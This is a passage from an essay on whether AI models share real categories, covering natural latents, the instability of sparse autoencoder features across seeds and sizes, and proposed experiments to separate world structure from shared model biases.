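We could use the bias rounded to the nearest tenth instead. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, a single run gives the right tenth about 90% of the time, and a run of 100,000 flips about 99% of the time. But rounding weakens mediation. If we know only that the bias is about 0.6, getting 640 heads in the first run is a reason to expect more than 600 in the second. Wentworth and Lorell use an even cruder summary, the median of a run, which amounts to whether most of the flips were heads. The two runs usually give the same answer, so the theorem implies that the exact bias nearly determines it, which is true except when the coin is almost fair.

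The theorem makes the strong assumptions that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the observations in the same way. So it can't decide between "green" and "grue", because people who use those concepts make different predictions about emeralds in 2031. It also doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. For example, a father's height and his son's are related, but there is nothing informative that we could work out exactly from either height alone.

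A natural latent can also be an artefact. Suppose a camera's faulty sensor gives every photograph a green tint, and two of its photographs have nothing else in common. The tint can be recovered from either one and accounts for everything they share. Alice and Bob would both find it, even though it comes from a fault in the camera and not from anything in the scenes photographed.

Even a natural latent that isn't an artefact may not unite a strong cluster. In the earlier example, a hundred brain features each differ slightly between the sexes, and knowing a person's sex makes any two halves of the list independent. Each half, with fifty features, identifies sex 86% of the time. If the list had a thousand features, each half would identify sex more than 99.9% of the time, and sex would be an excellent natural latent. Yet sex would still predict any single feature only 56% of the time. Natural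 latents are therefore closer to Khalidi's nodes, from which many other properties follow, than to Slater's cliques.

### Do the same features come back?

If a model had a definite list of concepts, tools for reading its activations should find the same list every time. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature, rebuilds a model's activations x from a few active features. It computes the strength of each feature as

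fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where training sets the weights w and the constants c. Training begins with random values, which depend on a number called the seed. The seed has nothing to do with the model under study, so a feature that appears with only one seed is a poor candidate for something the model really uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They saw similar instability in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. A newer type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, was less stable than an older type that penalises total activity. They recommend treating the features as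 a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report less discouraging results. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, and found that the stable features contributed most to rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of the space of activations in every run. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same floor using different axes, one choosing north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

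An autoencoder's size also affects which features it learns. Suppose a model encodes red as the direction (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a red square is (1, 1). An autoencoder with only those two features represents the red square by activating both at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A larger autoencoder can add a third feature along the diagonal and represent the red square with that feature alone, at strength √2, or about 1.4. A training penalty on total activity therefore favours adding a "red square" feature, even if the model never treats red squares as a separate kind of thing.

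In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders add information that smaller ones miss, and also split or combine features that smaller ones already have. The researchers could also break down a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There may therefore be no single correct autoencoder size for identifying a model's concepts.

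Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many cases, the features they found scored about as well on an automatic test of interpretability as features from trained models. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bridge" that comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. If two untrained networks both yielded that feature, their agreement would show only that both had received the word "bridge".

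These results are evidence against treating each feature as a separate concept in the model. They are weaker evidence about whether different models share concepts, because two autoencoders that disagree may be dividing up the same activations differently. Even perfect agreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds would only confirm what is in one model, and that model's concepts could still fail to match anything real.

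### Which comparison would help

For a representationalist, agreement between models is evidence for a category to the extent that the models share nothing else that would have produced the agreement. Vision and language models take different types of input, but they still have a good deal in common. Most of the models compared are transformers, and people chose both what to photograph and what to write about. Researchers could vary these shared factors one at a time to see whether the agreement depends on them.

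| Change | What loss of agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Replace web pictures with images from automatic cameras | People's choice of pictures produced it |
| Compare networks of very different designs | Shared architecture produced it |
| Train one network to describe scenes and another to steer through them | Shared aims produced it |
| Remove the real division and keep everything else | The division in the world produced it |

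The last change would separate the explanations best, and researchers could make it by simulating two worlds. One would have birds and mammals. In the other, traits such as feathers, hair and eggs would be just as common but occur in random combinations. Researchers would then train the same varied set of networks in both worlds, giving each network its own sample of animals. If the networks agreed on two groups only in the first world, the real clusters would be the best explanation. If they agreed just as well in the second, the agreement would have come from the networks.

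A shared bias towards simplicity might lead every network to the right groups when those groups are also the simplest ones. To test for this, the researchers could add a simple misleading cue, such as a grey background behind most of the birds, and see whether the networks sorted by the cue or by the animals. If they all sorted by the background, their agreement would be evidence of a shared preference for simple groupings rather than evidence that the groupings are real.

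If models trained for different purposes still agreed on a category, that would also support the claim that it is a natural kind in Franklin-Hall's sense, a category that inquirers with many different purposes would need.

A pragmatist can value agreement for other reasons. If a hospital replaces one model with another that sorts patients the same way, nurses can keep using the labels they know and compare this year's records with last year's. But two models may agree that some patients are low-risk because both learned from records of patients for whom doctors had ordered few tests. Both models' data would be missing the illnesses nobody tested for, and the hospital would find out only by testing some of the patients both models had labelled low-risk.
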